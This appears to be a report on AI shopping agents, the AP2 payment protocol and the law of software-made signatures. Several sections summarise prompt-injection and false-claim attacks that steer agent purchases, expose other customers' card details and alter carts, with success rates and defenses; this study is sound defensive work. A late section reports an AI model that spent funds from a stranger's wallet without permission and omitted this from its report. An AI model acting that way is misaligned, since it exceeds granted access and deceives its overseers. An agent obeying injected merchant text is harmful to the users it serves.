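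AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which the open mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 payment thirteen seconds after the mandate is issued. A $50 payment would also have met the limits.

### Steering the agent's choice

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) tested how easily a merchant could influence the choice of product. The test used a shopping system built to the first version of AP2, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash running all four agents. Each trial began with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes. With ordinary product descriptions, the system ranked sensible products first in ten trials. When one merchant's description contained hidden instructions, that merchant's product came first in all ten, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

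The experiment measured rankings rather than purchases, so a shopper might still have picked something else. It shows that the attack can work reliably, but because it used only one model and one request, it gives little idea of how other agents would respond.

A hidden instruction at least gives the model something to recognize and refuse. Louck and colleagues tried a method without one. Their merchant made a false factual claim about stock or about which product replaced which, so that the more expensive product seemed to be the sensible choice. They ran 90 scenarios on most models and counted how often the agent recommended that product:

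| Model | Recommended the costlier product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

AP2's sample agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and the 73.3% that the paper emphasizes comes from that model's successor. All 17 Google models in the study fell between those two figures, and larger models were no safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first seemed immune only because a limit on output length cut off its replies before they named a product, and the scoring counted those replies as refusals.

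Claude Opus 5 sometimes declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, and sometimes checked with the merchant or suggested a third product. Verifying a merchant's claim about stock is a better defense than ignoring it, because such claims are usually true and an agent that ignored them would keep trying to buy sold-out products. But if the agent can ask only the merchant, a dishonest merchant can repeat the lie.

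The weakness doesn't depend on AP2. On two unrelated agent systems, the false claim changed the choice in 30 of 30 trials and 29 of 30, compared with none of 30 on each system without the claim. When the researchers pasted the claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the claim from a web page, it recommended the costlier product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. Its defenses evidently worked better on text from the user than on retrieved pages, which are how an agent normally receives a merchant's text.

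### Other customers' cards and altered carts

In the version of AP2 that Debi and colleagues tested, the agent requests payment methods by sending the credential provider an email address. An attacker can try to make the agent send someone else's address. In their test, a dishonest user typed such requests, and the system revealed another customer's data in two of ten trials. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely; the 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 6% to 51%.

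Louck and colleagues moved the instruction into the merchant's product text, so that an honest user's agent would carry it out. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looked up another customer's payment methods in 45 of 50 trials. The lookup returned descriptions such as a card's brand and last four digits. Exposing these details is a privacy breach, but they are not enough to make a payment.

No mandate could have prevented this, because the lookup happens before any mandate for the purchase exists. The flaw resembles the one in Hardy's compiler, since the agent supplies a name and the credential provider supplies the authority to open the record. The provider could fix it by checking that the account belongs to the logged-in user. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug.

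The same model also altered carts. In 28 of 50 trials (56%), the merchant's instructions led to a signed cart with an item the merchant had not displayed, a changed price, or a total that didn't add up. The AP2 signatures on these carts were valid because the merchant, who was the attacker, had signed them.

The 90% and 56% come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers reworded their attacks. The lookup attack succeeded 32% of the time in the first round and 60% in the second, and the cart attack 14% and 34%. The final figures apply to an attacker who has had time to practice on the model, which is realistic for a merchant who can edit a product page as often as they like.

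The lookup attack's success rate also depended heavily on the model. In a separate comparison of eight models with 20 trials each, it ranged from 0% on GLM-5.2 to 100% on Mistral Large 3. Among Google's models, it was 5% on Gemma 4 and 95% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A merchant or bank that accepts mandates from many companies' agents can't control which model each agent uses.

### Raising the limits before the user signs

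An attacker can also target the limits themselves. In August 2026, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues published *Beyond the Mandate*, which catalogs 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight of them high. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built one and demonstrated five attacks that together cover those eight threats. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks are possible under certain conditions, but not how often they would work.

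In one demonstration, a user wants an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while the user is away. The agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares the proposed limits with the user's request.

1. A software update has loosened that agent's instructions, so it now accepts differences that appear to have a good reason.
2. The merchant's catalog states that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the recipient of the money will be known only at checkout.
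3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no recipient.
4. The shopping agent copies this into an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.
5. The trusted surface presents the higher limit as room for extra checkout costs, and the user approves it.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature is valid and the payment is within the signed limit, which is 60% above what the user asked for. The attack needs a dishonest merchant, a careless update and an inattentive user. Inattentive users may be common, judging by the experiments on co-signing.

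Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state clearly when there is no restriction on the recipient, and refuse a maximum above the user's own limit. To enforce that limit, the surface needs to get the $50 figure directly from the user. If the agent passed it on, an attacker who controlled the agent could change both the limit and the maximum.

Another demonstration involves the optional risk signals that travel with a mandate. Under AP2's specification, the trusted surface collects these signals, but in Google's sample code the shopping agent fills them in and nobody checks where the values came from. A thief with a stolen card number could run their own agent and have it report a low risk and a completed identity check. This agent is not a confused deputy, because it does what its dishonest operator wants.

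### Limits, cart checks and their cost

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on signed limits to contain the damage, much as a wallet relies on a scoped key.

Louck and colleagues checked how much two of these limits would have helped, a maximum amount and a list of permitted recipients. They applied them to the recorded results of successful attacks on 27 models:

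| Result of the attack | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker's account | 634 | The recipient list rejects all of them |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum of $349 rejects all of them |
| Cart contains an extra item at the same total | 597 | The limits accept all of them |
| Agent picks a costlier product | 567 | A tight maximum rejects all of them, but a generous one does not |

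Simple limits therefore prevent many problems when someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits and relies on the user to notice problems.

A maximum per payment also differs from a maximum in total. AP2 tells the part of the agent that the language model runs not to sign several purchases under one open mandate at the same time. Prompt injection could lead the model to break that rule. Credential providers and card networks may reject such duplicates, but they don't have to. If none of them did, five simultaneous purchases under the $120 mandate could cost

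5 × $120 = $600.

AP2 offers a separate budget limit for repeated payments, which works only if the companies checking it keep a running total.

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, with a separate measure for each of their attacks. For the card lookup, the agent passes on a session number instead of an email address. The server works out who is logged in and returns a single-use token tied to that session, cart and merchant. The agent therefore cannot request another customer's cards.

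To catch altered carts, ordinary code records each product and price when the merchant displays it. It later accepts a cart only if every line matches the record, the quantities are no higher than the user requested, the total is correct and the money goes to the merchant who displayed the product. In the tests, these checks blocked all seven kinds of altered cart and raised no false alarms. They compare numbers and identities and never interpret the merchant's text, so rewording an attack doesn't help.

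But the cart checks accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP's third measure therefore requires the user to confirm whenever the agent selects a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. It flagged all 68 carts. The researchers also tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It interrupted the user in all 16 cases without a stated budget and in none of the eight with one.

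The rule skips the question when the buyer has stated a budget. This would leave the buyer of the running shoes unprotected, although Louck and colleagues say it removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. Under the rule, "at most $120" would count as permission to spend $115, and the buyer would not be told about the $79 pair. People usually give a maximum to say what they can afford, and would still like to pay less. The rule also doesn't trigger the question if the attacker's product costs no more than the cheapest alternative, so a merchant could use a false claim to sell inferior shoes for $79.

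The whole defense takes about 20 milliseconds per purchase on a laptop processor and makes no calls to a language model. That includes an optional scanner for suspicious text, which is the least reliable part. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless descriptions in a stress test, and attackers who could see its verdicts reworded 79% of the cart-altering instructions to get past it.

### Verifiable Intent

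Mastercard, working with Google, introduced a related system called Verifiable Intent in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, argues that customers, merchants and banks need a shared record of what the customer authorized, because when an agent buys, they can't see what the customer chose as they can when a person taps a card or clicks "buy". Pico (2026) credits the system with answering the hard question of whether the person an agent claims to represent really authorized the agent.

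According to Legal Context Protocol, the record has up to three signed layers:

1. The card issuer signs a credential that links the customer to a payment method. It lasts about a year.
2. The customer signs the limits. They last about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase, or between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will act alone.
3. The agent signs the purchase, if it acts alone.

Verifiable Intent overlaps with AP2's mandates. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 coordinates how the parties define and pass on a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent lets them prove that consent later without relying on one company's private logs. Google and Mastercard have contributed both to the alliance so that it can develop common standards.

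The record would help in many disputes. If the agent had spent $150 on the running shoes or paid a merchant outside the approved list, the customer could show that the purchase broke the signed limits. If the customer had approved the exact pair and later denied it, the merchant could show the approval.

Kaushik describes merchants and card issuers checking the Verifiable Intent record before they approve a payment, and such a check could stop the $150 charge. Louck and colleagues therefore classify Verifiable Intent slightly too narrowly when they call it a tool for settling disputes after a purchase and not for preventing a bad one. Whether it happens before payment or during a dispute, the check compares the purchase only with the limits, not with what the customer wanted.

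The name therefore overstates what the system provides. The project's own description, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, offers only evidence that an agent's actions stayed within the scope a person delegated, so "verifiable authorization" would be more accurate. In a dispute over the $115 shoes, the record would support the merchant because the customer had authorized up to $120. The record would not include the false claim about the $79 pair. To find that claim, an investigator would need a copy of the product page as the agent saw it and a log of the agent's session.

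A second criticism, from an individual contributor's IETF draft with no official standing as a standard, is that the limits cover what the agent may buy and how it may pay, but do not tie the purchase to conditions at the time the agent acts. For example, a customer might authorize an agent to buy a train ticket to a meeting at any time in the next 30 days. If the organizer cancels the meeting, the authorization remains valid, so the agent can still buy the ticket. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but also gives the agent less time to find a good price.

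Fourez asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what its user asked and nothing more. Signed limits can show that the agent stayed within the amounts, merchants and dates the user specified, but not that it did what the user asked.

### What a mandate proves

AP2's designers intend the mandates and receipts to serve in a dispute as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The strength of that evidence depends on what the mandate contained and whose key signed it.

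A closed mandate signed with the user's own key is the strongest kind of mandate. It shows that the key was used to sign for this pair of shoes, from this merchant, for $115, and that the merchant cannot have changed the price afterwards. It doesn't show why the agent offered that pair, and it shows what the user saw only if the trusted surface displayed the purchase correctly. In AP2's example of a request to a wallet, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates, so the wallet has to check that the two match. A wallet that skipped this check could display $79 and sign for $115, much as Safe's altered website showed Bybit's signers one transaction while they signed another.

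If the user signed only limits, the user's signature covers the limits and the agent's covers the purchase. Together, the signatures show that the agent had permission to make a payment of this kind, but not that the user knew about this particular payment or would have agreed to it. Even the limits may not reflect what the user asked for, since the agent drafted them and may have taken the figures from the merchant, as with the $80 camera.

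A mandate signed with a provider's key records the provider's claim that the user approved it. The provider could have produced the same signature without the user, so the signature alone cannot settle a disagreement between them. GitHub's signature on a change made through its website has the same weakness. A provider could strengthen its case by keeping separate evidence of the approval, such as a signature from a passkey on the user's phone.

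A provider's key can sign limits as well as exact purchases. In AP2's $199 example, the provider signed the open mandate, which set the limits, and the agent signed the closed mandate for the exact purchase, so the user held neither key. If the user disputed the charge, the bank would have to decide whether to believe the provider's account of what its screen had shown and whether the user had agreed.

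## What the law reads into a signature made by software

A bank that has to decide whose version of events to believe needs legal rules as well as signatures. Few of those rules mention language models, but lawmakers have dealt with contracts made by machines since businesses began ordering stock automatically. The rules mostly bind the person who uses the software to what it signs, even if nobody looked at the document. They are less clear about software that a stranger has tricked.

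### Four things a signature might show

Mathematically, a valid signature establishes only that someone or something used the key. It could also be evidence that the signer had permission to use the key, that a person knew the content, and that a person meant it to take effect.

| Question | What could answer it | Example where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the real key make the signature? | The verification algorithm | A forgery |
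| Did the user of the key have permission for this? | A contract, a company policy or a signed limit, such as an AP2 mandate | The intruders who sent files to Adobe's signing service |
| Did a person know the content? | A record of what a trustworthy screen displayed | Bybit's signers, who saw a false display |
| Did a person mean it to take effect? | Instructions, earlier dealings and later conduct | A lawyer who signs a sample contract to test new software |

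The last three answers can vary independently. An employee may read an order carefully and fully intend it, yet lack permission to place it. When an agent pays a fake $45 invoice within its spending limit, it has permission, but no person knows about the payment. The owner meant the agent to pay bills, and the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether that intent covers a fake one.

### Responsibility and credit

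People also use signatures for different purposes. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes between holding a sender responsible for a message and giving the sender credit for it. A request to delete a file from a server needs someone's authority behind it. The organizer of a contest to factor a large number needs to know who deserves the prize.

A signature can be good enough for the first purpose and fail at the second. In one of Abadi's examples, retold here with names, Alice enters the contest and Bob runs it:

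1. Alice creates a short-term key pair and signs its public key with her long-term key.
2. She signs her entry with the short-term key and encrypts it so that only Bob can read it.
3. Charlie intercepts both messages. He signs Alice's short-term public key with his own long-term key, sends that to Bob, and forwards her entry.
4. Bob sees that the entry matches a key Charlie vouched for, and gives Charlie the prize.

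Charlie never had the short-term signing key and could not read the entry. If the message had been an order to delete a file, he would have gained nothing and been blamed for the order. Alice can protect her prize by also signing her name with the short-term key, because Charlie cannot sign his name with it.

An owner who authorizes a key for an agent, as Tempo's users do, is in Alice's position at step 1. The owner accepts responsibility for messages signed with that key, including ones they have never seen, but doesn't automatically deserve credit for them. For example, a student whose agent writes and signs an essay is responsible for any plagiarism in it but hasn't earned the grade.

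Abadi separates both ideas from non-repudiation. Even conclusive proof that someone sent a message may not settle who is responsible for it, because people can delegate authority, as when they let a friend withdraw money from their bank account. Contract law is mostly about responsibility, and it has to decide how far that delegation goes.

### Electronic agents in US law

The main US rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that 49 states have adopted, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The act defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A person can be an individual, a company or a public body, but not a program. The federal E-SIGN Act (text on govinfo) has nearly the same definition.

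Under this definition, a cryptographic signature is not always a legal one. The Act's official comments give the example of someone who uses a private key to gain access to a system, without intending to sign anything. An agent that logs in to a server with an SSH key performs much the same calculation as one that signs a contract, but only the contract signature is meant to have legal significance.

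Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. This fits a definition based on intent because the intent can come earlier. The comments explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In their example, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier within preset limits. The carmaker forms its intention when it sets up the system, and each order is then the carmaker's own act.

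This works well for stock ordering, because whoever sets the limits can predict the orders, but the owner of an agent based on a language model cannot list in advance what it might sign. The drafters assumed that programs could only follow preset instructions. However, they noted that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

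So the person who uses the agent is normally bound. Under E-SIGN, too, a contract does not lose its force just because an electronic agent made it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (as reproduced by Justia). Whether the action is attributable to that person depends on other law.

Neither statute has a rule for an agent that a third party has manipulated, and the comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* support arguments on both sides. They call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. They also say that a person can escape a signature by proving "fraud, forgery, or other invalidating cause", and that some people will likely claim a hacker intervened. Prompt injection fits neither description neatly, because the attacker originates the order without stealing the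 key or breaking into the machine. An innocent supplier probably has a stronger case than the owner, because the order came from the owner's own system through its normal channel. A supplier who planted the hidden text would have a much weaker case, since the owner could plead fraud.

The Act's rule on errors may let an individual escape a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, but it covers only errors that the individual makes in dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. The comments treat a mistake by the agent itself as a system error, which usually falls under the general law of mistake. A shopper whose own agent misreads a product page therefore cannot rely on the special rule. Some summaries suggest that the rule gives the owner more help than this. Future of Privacy Forum, for example, writes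 that individuals may escape transactions that shopping agents enter into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. It is less clear whether the rule protects a shopper who mistypes an instruction to an agent run by a technology company, because the parties could dispute whose agent it is.

### Signatures and seals in the EU

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a human being can create an electronic signature. A company or other legal person instead creates an electronic seal, to guarantee where data came from and that nobody has altered it. An agent is neither a human being nor a legal person, so anything it signs has to count as a person's signature or an organization's seal.

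A seal suits software better than a signature does, because companies can already use seals on code as well as documents, and a seal does not imply that any person read or approved the content. A "qualified" seal, the highest level, creates a legal presumption that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. Prompt injection does not contradict that presumption. If a stranger's email leads a company's agent to seal a false delivery certificate, the certificate still came from the company and nobody changed it afterwards. The company would therefore have no grounds to rebut the presumption, and would have to argue about the certificate's meaning under other law.

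Signatures raise a harder problem than seals because an "advanced" signature, the level below qualified, requires a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their "sole control". The rule for advanced seals requires control but not sole control, which suits organizations where several employees or machines use the same key.

The regulation allows a service provider to hold a signer's key in secure hardware, and the signer keeps sole control as long as only the signer can activate it. Sole control and security therefore both depend mainly on who can cause a signature rather than on who has the key. A person who approves each document on a phone keeps sole control. If the person gives an agent the PIN and outsiders can influence what it signs, for example by sending an email, it is difficult to maintain with "a high level of confidence" that only the owner controls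 the key. One could argue that the agent is just a tool, like a pen, and that the person's control is unaffected, but a pen is not open to this kind of outside influence.

Companies can avoid the question by giving agents a seal and reserving signatures for people. But only a qualified signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, so a seal may not be enough where the law requires a person to sign.

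The regulation leaves the formation and validity of contracts, including who is bound by them, to other EU law and the law of each member state. Those laws would also determine whether a third party's trick releases the owner from the contract. A valid seal is therefore strong evidence of where an order came from, but it does not settle whether the company must pay for the order.

### The UN model law of 2024

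The Model Law on Automated Contracting contains the most direct rules for agents' actions. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in July 2024 and later published a guide to it (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law covers systems that behave unpredictably, including ones based on AI, but it has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 7 determines whose action the software's action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, they follow it. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The court does not need to know what the person was thinking, and the person cannot disown an action just because it was unexpected.

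UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Once a court has attributed an action to a company, other law determines what the company owes. The model law also leaves open any claim the company may have against the business that supplied the agent.

Manipulation matters under Article 8, which countries may leave out. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

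- The person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

According to the guide, Article 8 also covers third-party interference. For example, a company might ask its agent to reorder ten office chairs, and hidden text in an email might lead the agent to sign a larger order.

| What happened | Likely result in the US | Likely result under Article 8 |
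|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 12 chairs, and the supplier knows nothing of the attack | The company is bound | The supplier can rely on the order |
| The agent orders 1,000 chairs for a company that always buys ten | The company may escape under the law of mistake, because the supplier had reason to suspect one | The supplier cannot rely on the order |
| The supplier planted the text | The company can plead fraud | The supplier cannot rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it |

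An attacker's modest changes to an order do more lasting legal damage than absurd ones, because an innocent supplier has no reason to question a modest order. The owner's spending caps, however, are most useful against large orders.

The first condition may also become harder to meet as prompt injection becomes better known. A supplier could argue that anyone who connects an agent to an inbox should expect attacks, since AP2's documentation describes them as infeasible to prevent. A narrower reading is better because, under the guide, courts should consider the particular action at the time it happened, and an owner can know that attacks occur without expecting an order for 1,000 chairs. On the supplier's reading, Article 8 would offer no protection against the best-known kind of third-party interference.

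Because the model law gives priority to whatever the parties agree, businesses that trade through agents can settle much of this beforehand. The European Law Institute is drafting terms for such contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from May 2026 that the institute has not yet approved.

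### An appeals court calls an agent a tool

A US ruling from August 2026 supports the view that an agent's actions belong to its user, although the case concerned access to a website, not a signature. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon said the assistant's access to its site violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

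The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on August 4. It found that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the judges concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

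Bristows' *Agentic AI* criticizes the court for ascribing the assistant's actions entirely to the user, when the assistant could not have navigated Amazon without instructions from Perplexity's servers. This objection is even stronger for an agent under attack, which may be following the user's request, the provider's instructions and a stranger's hidden text at the same time. Always attributing the agent's actions to the user is simple, but it can place the loss on the party who understands the system least. Bristows adds that customers may have little recourse under their contracts with AI suppliers.

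The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and nobody had hijacked the assistant. A court deciding whether a tricked agent's signature binds its owner would mainly use the ruling's premise that the agent itself is not a party.

### Should a key's owner be able to deny a signature?

Cryptographers say that digital signatures provide non-repudiation, which suggests that the owner of a key should be bound by every valid signature. One practical argument for this is that a supplier can check a signature but cannot see what an agent read before it signed. If every customer could cancel an order by saying "my agent was tricked", suppliers would have to confirm each order by phone, and signatures would save them little work. The customer also chose the agent, its limits and its access to the key,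 and so is better placed to prevent the problem.

UNCITRAL came close to this position in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Under that law, the recipient could sometimes treat a message as the apparent sender's even if someone else had sent it without permission, for example when the recipient had properly applied a checking procedure that the parties had agreed on. UNCITRAL now acknowledges that the rule in practice allocated risk between the parties. The 2024 model law has no equivalent, and its attribution rule only links an action to a person instead of to the machine.

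The opposing view is that a valid signature is evidence about a machine, which other evidence can outweigh. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* takes this view. Under the Act, no security procedure, however sophisticated, creates a presumption about who signed. Strong cryptography only carries more weight as evidence than a weak password would. People can challenge an electronic signature with evidence of forgery, just as they can a handwritten one.

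A calculation with invented figures shows why both sides have a point. Suppose a company's agent signs 10,000 orders in a year, and attackers steer it in five of them. The share of signatures that reflect what the company wanted is

9,995 / 10,000 = 99.95%.

Now suppose the company disputes 20 orders, namely the five from attackers and 15 that it wanted at the time but has come to regret. Among the orders that reach a judge, the share is only

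15 / 20 = 75%.

A signature is therefore excellent evidence for orders in general but much weaker when an order is disputed. Always binding the company would give the wrong result in a quarter of disputes, while accepting every denial would give the wrong result in the other three quarters.

The sensible compromise is to let the owner deny a signature but require the owner to prove the denial. The owner of an agent normally has its logs, the emails it read and the record of what it submitted for signing, none of which the supplier can see. Owners who kept no such records would usually lose, so they would have a good reason to keep them. The compromise doesn't work if someone other than the key's owner has the records.

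### The model that paid from a stranger's wallet

That happened in an incident OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that was working on a cryptocurrency trading app on June 26. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's task included getting the app's code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network where tokens have no cash value.

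Putting code on Sepolia costs a small fee in test tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend anything. The model first tried to get free tokens from developer services, and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases were public. Anyone with a recovery phrase can rebuild the wallet's signing key. The model found a wallet with enough tokens, considered whether it had permission to use it, and decided that using it was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It paid the fees, finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on September 25, during an audit of earlier runs.

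No attacker had injected any instructions, and the signatures were valid because the model had the right key. The wallet's owner had not permitted the payment, did not know about it and did not intend it. No one at OpenAI had chosen the wallet either.

If valid signatures always bound the key's owner, the owner would have to pay the fees. The network in effect applied that rule by charging the wallet once the signature verified. One defense of the rule is that a person who leaves a recovery phrase in public has given up control of the wallet. But the rule exists to protect people who rely on signatures, and OpenAI did not rely on this one, because its own model made it. Even under that rule, the owner could accept the charge as final on the network and still ask OpenAI for the money back.

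If a signature is only rebuttable evidence, the owner has a better argument but no easy way to prove it. The transaction looked like any other payment from that wallet. The best evidence was in OpenAI's internal logs, and OpenAI didn't notice it for three months. Without those logs, an owner could show only that the phrase was public and that many people could therefore have signed. With real money at stake, a fair procedure would have to give the owner access to the operator's records.

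The 2024 model law suggests a better starting point, which is to attribute an action to the person who uses the *system* rather than to the owner of the *key* that signed it. When a company's agent signs with the company's key, these are the same company. Here the key belonged to a stranger, but OpenAI was using the system, so under the model law it could not have disowned the action by calling it unexpected. The model law applies only to contracts, and a fee on a test network may not involve one, but UNCITRAL says its concepts may offer guidance in other areas of law.

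Isolating OpenAI's own keys would not have helped, because the model used someone else's. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring. According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI warns in its report that a model may decide an action is harmless enough and take it without asking the account's owner.

### Could a model's goals count as the signer's intent?

That warning describes the model almost as if it were a person who had decided to sign. Stockopedia reported that one of the judges at the hearing in the Amazon case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Perplexity argued that its assistant had none apart from what the user directed it to do.

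The wallet incident challenges that position because no user had told the model to spend a stranger's tokens. The model looked for a way to reach its goal, considered a reason not to use the one it found, and used it anyway. Courts cannot observe people's intentions directly either, so they usually infer them from this sort of behavior. If a model's goals never count, nobody may have intended a harmful act. A law that punishes only intentional access to a computer might then apply to neither the agent, which is not a person, nor a user who never wanted the access.

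There are good reasons, however, not to treat those goals as the signer's intent. A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its action, and its goals can change with the text it reads. If hidden instructions lead an agent to pursue an attacker's aim, a court that looked to the agent's goals would find the payment fully intended, and the owner would be worse off for having been attacked. Even a human employee's intent does not bind an employer unless the employee had authority to act. The wallet's owner had given the model no such authority, so a finding that the model meant to pay would not have made the payment the owner's.

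Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts can determine whether a transaction binds a person by asking what authority the person delegated and whether the agent stayed within it, without deciding whether a machine has intent or consciousness. Under the US statutes, the intention comes from how a person programs and uses the machine, and Article 7 of the model law requires no inquiry into anyone's state of mind.

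State of mind still matters in some disputes, such as those about mistake or good faith, but there too it can be a human's state of mind that counts. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for finding a person's intention in the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment, but decided to leave the matter to judges, partly because national laws vary so much. Under that approach, a judge in a case like the wallet incident would ask what OpenAI's staff knew about how the model tended to behave when they gave it internet access and a task that required tokens. For harm that nobody intended, lawmakers could require operators to take reasonable care, which again would not depend on whether the model had any intentions.
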